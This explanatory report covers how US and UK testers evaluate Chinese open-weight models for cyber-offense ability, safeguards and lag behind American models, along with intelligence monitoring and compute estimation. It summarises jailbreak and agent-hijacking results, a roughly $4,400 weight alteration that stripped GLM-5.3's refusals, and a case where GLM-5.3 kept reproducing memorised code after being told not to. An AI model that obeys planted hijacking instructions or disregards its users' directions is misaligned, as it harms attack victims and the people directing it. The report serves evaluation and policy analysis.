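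The testers then used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. This test covered one attacker task and one attack route, which is presumably why the official conclusion is only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than its open-weight peers. After release, resistance to hijacking is likely to last longer than refusals, because the person running the model wants to keep that resistance.

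### The ability scale

CAISI combines its benchmark scores into one number per model, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Suppose a group of students each sit some of the same exam questions. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, a statistician can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, both on the same scale. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In its version of the method, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

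chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

The 400 fixes the size of a point. A model that gains 400 points multiplies its odds of solving any given task by ten, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. (Chess ratings use the same convention.)

If a leading model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. For a model 200 points lower, the odds are smaller by a factor of about 3.16 (the square root of ten), which gives about a 24% chance of success. For a model 400 points lower, the odds are 1 to 10, which gives about a 9% chance.

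The same gap has much less effect on an easy task. If the leader succeeds 99% of the time, a model 400 points lower still succeeds about 91% of the time. This is one reason models far apart on the scale can get similar exam scores.

In CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), the model scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30. The gap to Opus 4.6 is almost exactly the 200 points used in the example. The gap to GPT-5.5 is 460 points, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

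A single score hides how a model's ability varies across types of task, because the method assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber ability. The score also depends on which benchmarks CAISI uses (16 in the May evaluation, 15 for overall ability in the July one), so comparing models within one chart is safer than comparing them across two.

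### What the tests have found

The series began with three DeepSeek models, which CAISI compared with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

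Press accounts of the full study give rates for particular tasks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that one DeepSeek model tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of hijacking tests, compared with 4% for American models. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases but never got GPT-5 to do so.

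Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the study as proof that "American AI dominates", but at least one of its claims, that American AI is cheaper to use, deserves less weight than he gave it. As Cybernews points out, the study compared one very large DeepSeek model with one small American model. When CAISI repeated the cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

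In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In cyber tests, Kimi beat DeepSeek on CVE-Bench, 50.5% to 36.7%, but both scored 40.0% on Cybench, where GPT-5 reached 73.5%. Kimi was heavily censored in Chinese, matching about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English. The published results cover ability, censorship and downloads, so they do not show whether Kimi's refusals were better than DeepSeek's.

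By the following summer, GLM-5.2 was refusing most openly malicious cyber requests even when jailbroken. CAISI has probably changed its questions and jailbreaks since 2025, so the difference between the earlier 94% and the new figure is not a reliable measure of improvement. Still, the difference is large, and it is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers neglect refusals altogether.

The security company Irregular found the same limits on GLM-5.2's ability as the government testers did. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model showed technical depth comparable to that of American models on self-contained tasks, but it failed every scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks in which each step depends on the ones before. Irregular concluded that the model's main weakness was sustaining a long attack.

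#### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, so a warning was available before the release of the weights, which Moonshot could not undo. Testing this early meant a narrower assessment, because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed only a selection of cyber evaluations.

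Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It reached some earlier milestones but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

The testers also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 got to step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven.

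UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. That is a reasonable reading of the successful attempt, but the simulation is easier than most real networks because nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers included a route to the goal. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, since it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 45%.

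The assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI's own report, completed two weeks earlier, gives 21.4%. A difference of two or three points between reports may therefore come from the test set-up rather than the models. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 within this assessment is more trustworthy, particularly since Kimi K3 also got further into the simulated network.

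#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after the delay described earlier, and at least three outside organizations have since tested it. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and estimated that the model trails the leading American systems by around four months.

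Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the model can build complete exploits on its own and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview did so in 56.

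On a private Anthropic benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports. There were too few successes on either test to show a difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 on the private benchmark comes from four tasks and could also be luck.

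Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's 50 successes in 410 attempts come to 12%. Both figures can be right because the two companies counted different things. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, Z.ai measured how many milestones the model reached, counting any reached in at least one of three revisions. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored each attempt separately.

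Mythos Preview shows the same effect. It reached 57.2% of the milestones in CAISI's test and produced complete exploits in 14% of Anthropic's attempts. UK AISI and CAISI counted tasks rather than attempts, and the leading models succeeded on an average of 20 out of 41. An assessor should find out what each ExploitBench score counts before comparing two of them.

Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. Kumari reports that in one session it found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack on Chrome from already public flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Because the people involved were professionals, these cases show how much the model speeds up an expert,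 but they are not good evidence about what a beginner could do with it.

The most quoted result is that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards "between 64% and 100% of the time", while the same methods failed against Claude, Anthropic's family of models, with its safeguards on. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* points out that the range combines separate conditions. Two ways of prompting the released model produced rates of 64% and 92%. The 100% came from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered to weaken its refusals. Outsiders cannot alter Claude's weights, so the 100% figure mostly reflects Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3's weights rather than how well it trained the model to refuse.

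Altering the model to remove its refusals cost about $4,400 in computing, ITmedia reports, in line with the congressional estimate given earlier. Afterwards the model refused only 2 to 12% of harmful requests on three public benchmarks. It lost very little ability, doing as well as before on science and losing at most a few percent on some of the cyber tests.

Tom's Hardware finds this less alarming than Anthropic does. Altered versions of open models are already common online, and running one as large as GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. That is a real obstacle for an amateur but a much smaller one for a state or a well-funded criminal group, which can rent the computing power.

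The same article points out that Anthropic sells competing closed models, is considering a stock market listing and has been campaigning for more regulation, so the company has obvious reasons to portray a free Chinese rival as dangerous. Even so, CAISI independently ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability, and according to Tom's Hardware, the agency found automated exploits on a level similar to Mythos. The private benchmark and the exact success rates of Anthropic's prompting methods rest on the company's word, though an outside tester with the weights could check the success rates.

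Irregular's results, published in October, support the main claim about safeguards, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. The model completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none. Z.ai had evidently made progress on long chains of dependent steps, the weakness Irregular had identified. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though on a somewhat different test.

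Some of GLM-5.3's high scores in Irregular's tests may reflect recall instead of discovery. When the model searched open-source software for flaws, code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers told it not to.

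Possible memorization weakens any score based on well-known public code, probably including Z.ai's CyberGym result. It does not explain the browser flaws in Anthropic's session, which the model could not have memorized because they were previously unknown.

Chinese developers have released stronger models since. CAISI had stopped publishing by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and the outside results given earlier for that model came from a private company, Artificial Analysis. Private testers can do much of this work, but they have less access to classified expertise, and some, such as Anthropic, have products to sell.

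### How far behind the Chinese models are

Testers usually measure a Chinese model's lag by finding the American model closest to it in capability and counting the months between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this separately for short tasks and for long attacks. The short tasks are 70 exercises that range in difficulty from beginner level to the level of an expert with more than ten years' experience. The long attacks take place in simulated networks such as The Last Ones. Some of the lags below are simply the difference between two release dates.

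| Model | Source of the estimate | What it covers | Closest American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own scores, in CAISI's reading | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
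| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber ability | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as The Straits Times reports | Cyber ability | Leading US systems | About 4 months |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro alone lags the American frontier range from two to eight months, mostly because they use different tasks. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks for its technical report, and on those its model was roughly level with the frontier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included private tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. The larger gap on those tests suggests that developers' own scores overstate their models' abilities. DeepSeek could have got its result without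 cheating, because every company trains hardest on the skills it plans to advertise.

Both Chinese models look closer to the frontier on short cyber tasks than on long attacks. UK AISI treats its network results as the weaker evidence because they come from fewer simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real lag could be slightly shorter than it measured.

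The averages cited near the beginning also cover different groups. The three-month average is for open-weight systems from any country, and the average of six and a half months is for China's best models. The lag is also shorter when counted from the first public release of a model comparable to Mythos Preview instead of from Anthropic's restricted launch in April 2026.

The 2026 estimates of how far the best Chinese model at the time lagged in cyber ability range from four months to a little under seven. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. The estimated lags in overall ability are longer and show less of a trend, with eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2.

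If American models start improving faster, the gap in ability will grow even if a rival stays four months behind. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026, and warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match them. If Anthropic's ExploitBench figures are right, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on that test about four months later.

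The lag also doesn't measure price, which affects how many attackers can use a model and how often. UK AISI calculates that, at advertised rates, one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts could make up for a low success rate, but they would not help with a step the model can never get past.

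The lag gives defenders time to repair their systems before an ability that companies keep behind filters becomes available without filters. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The protection this gave depends on how many of those flaws the software's owners fixed before August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

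## Monitoring development that is not made public

An outsider needs a copy of a model to test it, or at least an account on the service that runs it. American testers normally have neither for a model a Chinese company uses only internally, a system a foreign army has built for itself, or a model that is still in training. Such models can do harm before anyone releases them. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still experimental, and a Chinese lab could have a similar accident.

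Developers also have a growing reason to use their models internally. According to CNAS, the Chinese company MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model handled 30 to 50% of its own development workflow. If that is even roughly right, a company could gain by reserving its best model for its own researchers for a few months.

Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that China operates models outsiders cannot get, so its true distance from the United States "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". The lags in the previous section compare published models, so they exclude both these models and the ones American companies have not released.

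### What each source shows and misses

Advanced chips are the easiest input to AI development to track, because few factories make them and the best chips need American permission to enter China. But export licences don't reliably show how many chips arrive. The Cipher Brief reports that the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but that none had been delivered because Beijing was steering its big platforms towards domestic suppliers.

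Smuggling causes the opposite error. Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, describes restricted chips moving through distributors, shell companies, freight forwarders and ports in Southeast Asia. A prosecution exposes one such route and establishes a minimum number of chips that got through, but nobody knows what share of the traffic investigators catch. Chinese companies can also remotely rent chips located in a third country, so no chips cross the Chinese border.

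On China's own production, Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei may make only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. CNAS cites the same institute for its estimate that American computing capacity would be more than ten times China's without exports of advanced chips. The two figures are consistent, but because both rely on the same institute, neither independently confirms the other.

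Satellite images can show where AI chips might be. A large data center needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, and an analyst can measure both to estimate how much power the site could draw. Images taken months apart show roughly when a building was ready. The images do not show which chips are inside, whether the halls are full or who is renting them. A site that answers chatbot questions can look the same from above as one that is training a new model. Electricity records could reduce this uncertainty, but foreign grid operators have little reason to share them.

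Procurement notices give some idea of what a government wants. CNAS uses Chinese military contracts to show that the armed forces are buying systems built on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. A notice is good evidence that a unit intended to buy a product, but weaker evidence that the product worked or that anyone used it. The most sensitive purchases presumably never appear in public.

Scientific papers and patents reveal more about methods, and sometimes about the hardware a developer used, but intentions are harder to infer from them. Feith reports that the research firm Strider found more than 2,700 Chinese papers on weaknesses in electricity grids, including hundreds that it considers highly relevant to an attack on the American grid. Engineers who want to protect China's grid would write many of the same papers, but military institutions were involved in some of those Strider found,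 which is more suggestive of offensive intent.

Publications also arrive late. CNAS describes an automated telescope system that Chinese scientists released in November 2025, which ran on a DeepSeek model that was almost a year old. Someone who judged Chinese science by the paper on that system would have been looking at work done with the previous generation of AI.

Job advertisements can be more timely. A company that needs engineers to run tens of thousands of chips, or specialists in automated hacking, has to recruit them. But an advertisement may stay up after the company has filled the post or abandoned the project, and a military laboratory can recruit quietly through universities. Court cases sometimes reveal covert recruitment. In January 2026, a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material while he secretly built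 a business in China. Analysts can learn a lot from such a case about what one man was after, but little about what a Chinese lab did with the material.

American AI companies hold another kind of evidence, because Chinese developers use their services. In adversarial distillation, a developer collects the answers of another company's model in bulk, in breach of that company's terms, to train its own model. Feith says that in April 2026 the White House described industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. CNAS says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported such campaigns, and that the developers named are DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The questions sent from these accounts could show which abilities a rival is trying to improve, but not how well the resulting model performs. The companies that publish the accusations also compete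 with the developers they accuse.

This source of information may also shrink as Chinese models improve. Anthropic could describe a largely automated hacking campaign by a probable Chinese group because the group used Anthropic's model. CNAS points out that Anthropic would not have had this view of the campaign if the group had run a Chinese model privately.

Chinese regulators have more information than any of these sources can provide. CNAS lists rules that give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, in addition to the registration and security assessment described earlier. But these requirements apply mainly to products offered to the public.

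No treaty gives American inspectors access to Chinese labs, so human sources and intercepted communications are probably the only ways to learn the results of a secret test, an order to skip a test or the purpose of a military project. But a human source may exaggerate or be working for the other side, and engineers in an intercepted conversation may be wrong about their own project. The public usually can't check the resulting claims, because publishing the evidence could expose the source.

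### Estimating a training run

An analyst who has a chip count can turn it into an estimate of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model:

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × utilization × seconds

Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips of about the same class as Nvidia's H100, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that the company gets 40% of that speed. It trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

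100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or closer to 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 150 megawatts, roughly the average use of 125,000 American homes. The equipment to supply that much power is hard to hide from a satellite.

A run of this size would be about 15 times larger than the biggest known Chinese runs, which had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026, according to the ChinaTalk estimate given earlier. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from the American company xAI. The imaginary Chinese company would therefore be working at a scale that American companies had reached by 2025.

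DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for outsiders to check the method. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 37 billion parameters per token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with similar raw speed. At full speed those hours would yield about 10²⁵ operations, so the two figures agree if DeepSeek achieved about 33% utilization, which is plausible. The check shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent, but not that it reported all of its chips.

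An analyst studying a secret project has to guess most of the inputs. The table holds the duration at 90 days and varies only the number of chips and their utilization.

| Chips | Utilization | Operations in 90 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 75 MW |
| 50,000 | 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 75 MW |
| 100,000 | 25% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 150 MW |
| 100,000 | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 150 MW |
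| 100,000 | 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 150 MW |
| 200,000 | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 300 MW |
| 200,000 | 50% | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 300 MW |

The highest estimate is about eight times the lowest, even though none of the inputs is extreme. The true uncertainty is wider. If the site's chips do half as many operations per watt as assumed, an estimate based on its power supply will be double the true figure. If the company uses most of its capacity to serve customers, the estimate could be ten times too high.

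A smaller site, with about 32,000 of these chips and 48 megawatts of power, could still perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. China's draft export rules would require a licence at that many operations. A company could also divide the work between several buildings, though moving data between them would slow training.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks despite using less than a tenth as many training operations. Distillation weakens the connection further, because a developer that trains on another model's answers benefits from the compute used to build that model. Analysts can reasonably use compute to judge whether a project is large enough to deserve attention, but should be wary of using it to predict test scores.

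### Looking for safeguards

Compute is an even weaker indicator of whether a model is safe. Two companies could each spend 3 × 10²⁶ operations on training, and one might test the resulting model for months while the other connects it to the internet immediately. Their data centers would look identical. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests uses a small part of the total compute, and restricting what it can access uses almost none.

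Evidence about people and decisions is more useful, such as how many staff work on misuse and loss of control, whom they report to, and whether they have ever delayed a project. Chinese job titles can mislead because *anquan*, the word for "safety," also covers political security, so a large "safety" team may consist mostly of censors. Several senior safety staff leaving at once would be a warning sign, although people also leave for better pay.

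Outside testing is stronger evidence if the tester is independent and received the model before the company began using it widely. For a secret model, even a confidential contract with a testing institute would show that someone outside the project had a chance to object.

A lab whose incident reports record many small failures may have better monitoring than a lab that records none, so the analyst should look at what the company did after each failure. A lab that runs agents every day for a year and reports no failures has been very lucky, is not looking for them, or is not disclosing them.

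Defectors and whistleblowers could provide the most direct evidence. A former engineer might know that a team switched off monitoring to meet a deadline, which no satellite could detect. But such people often have a grievance or hope for asylum, and one person may have seen only one team. Analysts can use other sources to check parts of the story, such as whether the data center existed when the engineer claims to have worked there, but confirming those parts would not prove the claim about safeguards.

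### How the US government is organized

Several of the 18 US intelligence agencies have some responsibility for foreign AI. In 2021 the CIA set up a China Mission Center. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in the agency's announcement that the center would unify its work on China. The CIA also created a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which CBS News reported would follow foreign technological development, climate change and global health. In October 2025 the next director, John Ratcliffe, raised the agency's cyber intelligence center to the rank of mission center, The Record reports. The National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, has an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. CAISI is outside the intelligence agencies.

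Jay Clayton became director of national intelligence in August 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the president chose him in October to also lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, it must also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents.

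Jay Clayton's appointment could help bring secret intelligence into AI policy. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models. So far, though, the task force seems to be looking mostly at American companies. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, says it is concentrating on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

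Clayton's two jobs may also conflict. He leads the effort to keep America ahead and oversees the estimates of how close China is, and an alarming estimate would strengthen the case for that effort. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as Cybernews reports. There is no public evidence that his dual role has distorted an assessment, but it is a good reason for outside review.

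The Senate Intelligence Committee says in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it has repeatedly heard of a gap in how the government engages American AI companies about foreign spying. The companies may see the first signs of a distillation campaign, while government agencies may know who is behind it. The committee wants faster security clearances for leading AI companies and researchers, or one-time access to classified material. Its bill would also create a three-year pilot program in which the National Security Agency's AI center shares threat intelligence with developers.

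The agencies also seem to lack a clear leader on AI. Avril Haines, the Biden administration's intelligence director, designated a chief AI officer for all of them, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that no statute establishes the post and that it is unclear whether anyone now fills it. The House bill would establish the post in law, and the Senate bill would have the officer review AI policies. Much of what both bills propose on AI concerns the tools that American agencies use. The same is true of the fiscal 2026 intelligence law, whose AI provisions, as listed by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), include a ban on DeepSeek on intelligence systems.

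Proposals to improve open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as the notices and papers described above, have had less success in Congress. The House proposed major reforms in 2025, but the final law did not include them. This year's House bill would require the intelligence director to tell Congress how much money and how many full-time staff each agency devotes to the work. Congress probably does not have a reliable picture of the effort today if it has to ask for those numbers.

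Feith wants a formal mission, led by the intelligence agencies, to identify strategically important American companies and study how China targets them. This would do more to protect American secrets than to reveal Chinese ones, though knowing what Beijing is trying to steal would also show the agencies what Chinese developers lack. Matthew Wein, a former Homeland Security adviser, told The Cipher Brief that a national strategy would help companies understand how the government assesses China's capabilities. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expects ODNI's emphasis on AI to pressure the government to review its cuts to research budgets.

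### The "Red Lines" report

In June 2026, CNAS published the most detailed public proposal for improving this work. Its author, Daniel Remler, who previously led AI policy in a State Department technology office, argues that the government should judge Chinese systems by what they can do and pay less attention to how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a hacking campaign without human help endangers an American hospital whether or not an American model is better.

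Remler also thinks rankings lead to bad policy. If the American lead is steady or growing, officials may relax while Chinese systems acquire dangerous abilities. If the lead shrinks, officials who don't know what Chinese models can do may conclude that China is about to win. With an absolute threshold, officials could set a more specific goal, such as delaying until after 2028 the day when Chinese AI can sustain a certain kind of automated attack.

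His own forecast was a fair test of the approach. He judged that leading Chinese models still needed human guidance for complex, multi-step exploits, but could start to speed up attackers' work substantially sometime in 2026. Within three months, in the tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 described earlier, one model had completed a simulated network attack and the other had built whole exploits.

The case against relative measures is weaker for defense, because a longer lead gives defenders more time for repairs. CNAS accepts that a wider gap would reduce some risks. It also admits that today's benchmarks do not fully support absolute judgments, since nobody has established what score makes a model dangerous in practice. An analyst therefore needs absolute measures to decide whether a threat exists and relative ones to estimate how much time defenders have. For secret models, it is more practical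 to ask whether a threat exists than how large the gap is, because nobody can calculate a gap between two models they have not seen.

CNAS's first recommendation is that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of every major Chinese release within 72 hours and have any classified findings ready for officials within 96. CAISI would announce in advance which developers it covers, including at least the seven leading Chinese ones. The report's summary lists Baidu among the seven, but its main text lists ByteDance instead. CAISI would use a standard set of tests, including tests for hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. CNAS asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year for this work.

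A deadline would address the delays in Commerce's assessments of Chinese models. When CNAS wrote, Commerce had published only three, all weeks or months late. But 72 hours is very short, given that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared a month after the model and even its narrower assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. A rushed test could make a dangerous model look harmless, so an early assessment should include a plain warning that the model may be more capable than its scores suggest. CNAS argues that even a preliminary warning is better than none while companies are already adopting the model.

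The proposed classified program would run at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Defense Department and ODNI would supply realistic threat scenarios, and testers would examine how Chinese models perform in military planning, automated hacking and the design of biological weapons. They could ask questions that would be irresponsible to publish. The laboratories would then issue unclassified summaries and risk ratings. The program would improve knowledge only of models that the government can obtain.

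Twice-yearly reports on China's whole AI industry, including its supply chains, would better cover development that is not made public. Analysts could combine evidence on chips, power, money and staff, and Congress could compare one report with the next. A House bill from November 2025, the China AI Power Act, would require a similar report once a year. CNAS prefers two a year because the field changes quickly.

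Some of the report's criticisms also quickly became outdated. It said UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications, but within six weeks UK AISI had helped publish the Kimi K3 assessment. In the United States, CAISI had stopped publishing by November, which left the public record even further from what CNAS wanted.

### Past mistakes and how to state confidence

American intelligence has overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, officials estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". Satellites then photographed the launch sites, and by September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. Analysts had some evidence of Soviet production capacity but very little about how many missiles Soviet leaders had decided to build. The Air Force, which wanted more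 American missiles, tended to favor the highest estimates.

An analyst could easily repeat this mistake with AI by taking Huawei's maximum output, assuming that every chip works, adding a generous figure for smuggling and assigning the total to a single secret project. Each assumption might look cautious from a security point of view, but together they could greatly overstate the project's computing power.

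Most people made the opposite mistake with DeepSeek, paying little attention to work that was largely public. In December 2024, the company published a detailed report on V3, the model on which it built R1. In January 2025, R1 performed close to the best American reasoning models, and investors took almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day.

Many then overcorrected by repeating that DeepSeek had built its model for under $6 million. That figure covered only the rental price of chips for V3's final training run. It left out research, failed experiments and the cost of owning the hardware. Within a few weeks, the same people could have first underestimated the company's ability and then overestimated its efficiency.

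Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Senate bill would write into law, sets rules for how intelligence agencies express uncertainty. It defines "likely" as a 55 to 80% chance and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. It treats confidence separately, as a judgment about the quality of the evidence. An analyst can think an event is likely but have low confidence in that view. The directive forbids stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

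For the imaginary 150-megawatt site, an analyst might write that the company very likely has at least 50,000 advanced chips there, and that the chance it used most of them for a single training run is roughly even. In a separate sentence, the analyst would state moderate confidence in the chip count, because it rests on visible power equipment, and low confidence in the purpose, because there is no inside source. On safeguards, the analyst may have to write that there is no evidence either way. If the report says "We found no sign of safety testing," a hurried official could easily conclude that the company does none, although the sentence describes only the results of the search.

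The analyst should also say what evidence would change the judgment, such as a delivery record showing older chips or an account from an engineer who worked on the project, and set a date to review each estimate. CNAS warned that a system unable to exploit software on its own in early 2026 might be able to do so by the end of the year, so an assessment that was right when written can be wrong six months later.

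## Tracing harm from misuse in cyberattacks and biology

A model with weak safeguards does no harm until someone uses it, and most people who download one never attack anything. To judge how much danger a model adds, an assessor has to trace five steps from the download to the harm done to a victim, each with its own test.

1. An attacker obtains the model. Server files or account logs should show which model he ran and on whose computers.
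2. He removes or gets around its limits. The test is whether the copy he used, prompted the way he prompted it, does what the developer says it will refuse.
3. He gains an ability he lacked, or can do something much faster or more cheaply than before. The test compares him with a similar attacker who has the best other tools.
4. He attempts an attack. Plenty of people could do harm and don't, so this step needs evidence of an attempt on a real target.
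5. The defenses fail. Investigators have to establish that he got in and what he took or broke.

Investigators can usually document that someone attempted an attack, and often which AI model they used. Proving that AI gave the attacker a new ability is much harder, because nobody can rerun the attack without AI.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools already available. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into small companies. 20 would succeed without AI, 25 with the best existing alternative, perhaps an older open-weight model, and 30 with a newly released model. The new model leads to ten more break-ins than no AI would, but its marginal risk is only five, because the criminals could have managed 25 without it.

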